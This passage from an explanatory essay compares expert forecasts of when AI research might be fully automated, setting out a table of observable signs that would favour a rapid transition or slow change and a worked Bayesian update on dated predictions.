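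The experts also disagree publicly, so a layperson cannot simply defer to them, but the range of their opinions can still be useful. Erdil is on the calmer side of the debate, yet his 20% is twice the probability that Rabi refused to call remote. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan. The superforecasters gave much lower figures in 2022, but that was before the results they had thought so improbable occurred. The base-rate argument against living at the hinge of history has little bearing on these forecasts, since a technology can change the world within a few years without making this century the most influential of all.

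### Observations that would favour each view

Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will learn to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop. News of either would sound like a sign of a transition, but Erdil predicts both even though he expects full automation only in 2040. Failure to do these things by the end of 2027 would be more informative, and would count more heavily against Kokotajlo than against Erdil, because Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year.

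The table lists some observations on which the views differ more.

| What to watch | Would favour a transition within a few years | Would favour slow change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | Agents complete 70% or more unaided by mid-2027, and improve quickly at their weakest kinds of work | Success levels off well below that |
| Progress inside laboratories | It speeds up sharply without more computing power | It stays steady, or follows spending on chips |
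| AI in open-ended research | AI proposes new questions and methods that experts adopt | AI still mostly solves problems that people set |
| Use in ordinary work | Daily use and effects on profit jump within a year or two | Daily use rises by a few percentage points a year |

The second row bears most directly on the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo, because a software-only explosion by definition does not need more chips. The last row bears on Shumer's claims and on Narayanan and Kapoor's. Someone who expects an explosion could be right even if ordinary work changed little beforehand.

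The dated forecasts will settle less than people may hope. A listener might find Erdil and Kokotajlo equally credible and take their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as 20% and 50%. If none has happened by then, Erdil will have given that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo 50%, a likelihood ratio of 1.6, so the listener should put 62% on Erdil's view of AI and 38% on Kokotajlo's. An explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1.

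Better evidence could come sooner from inside the AI companies, but they decide how much of it to publish. OpenAI has released detailed figures on its agents' failures as well as their successes, and Google has begun to do something similar. Anthropic let METR examine its research for three months but then, according to Naam, made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the report.
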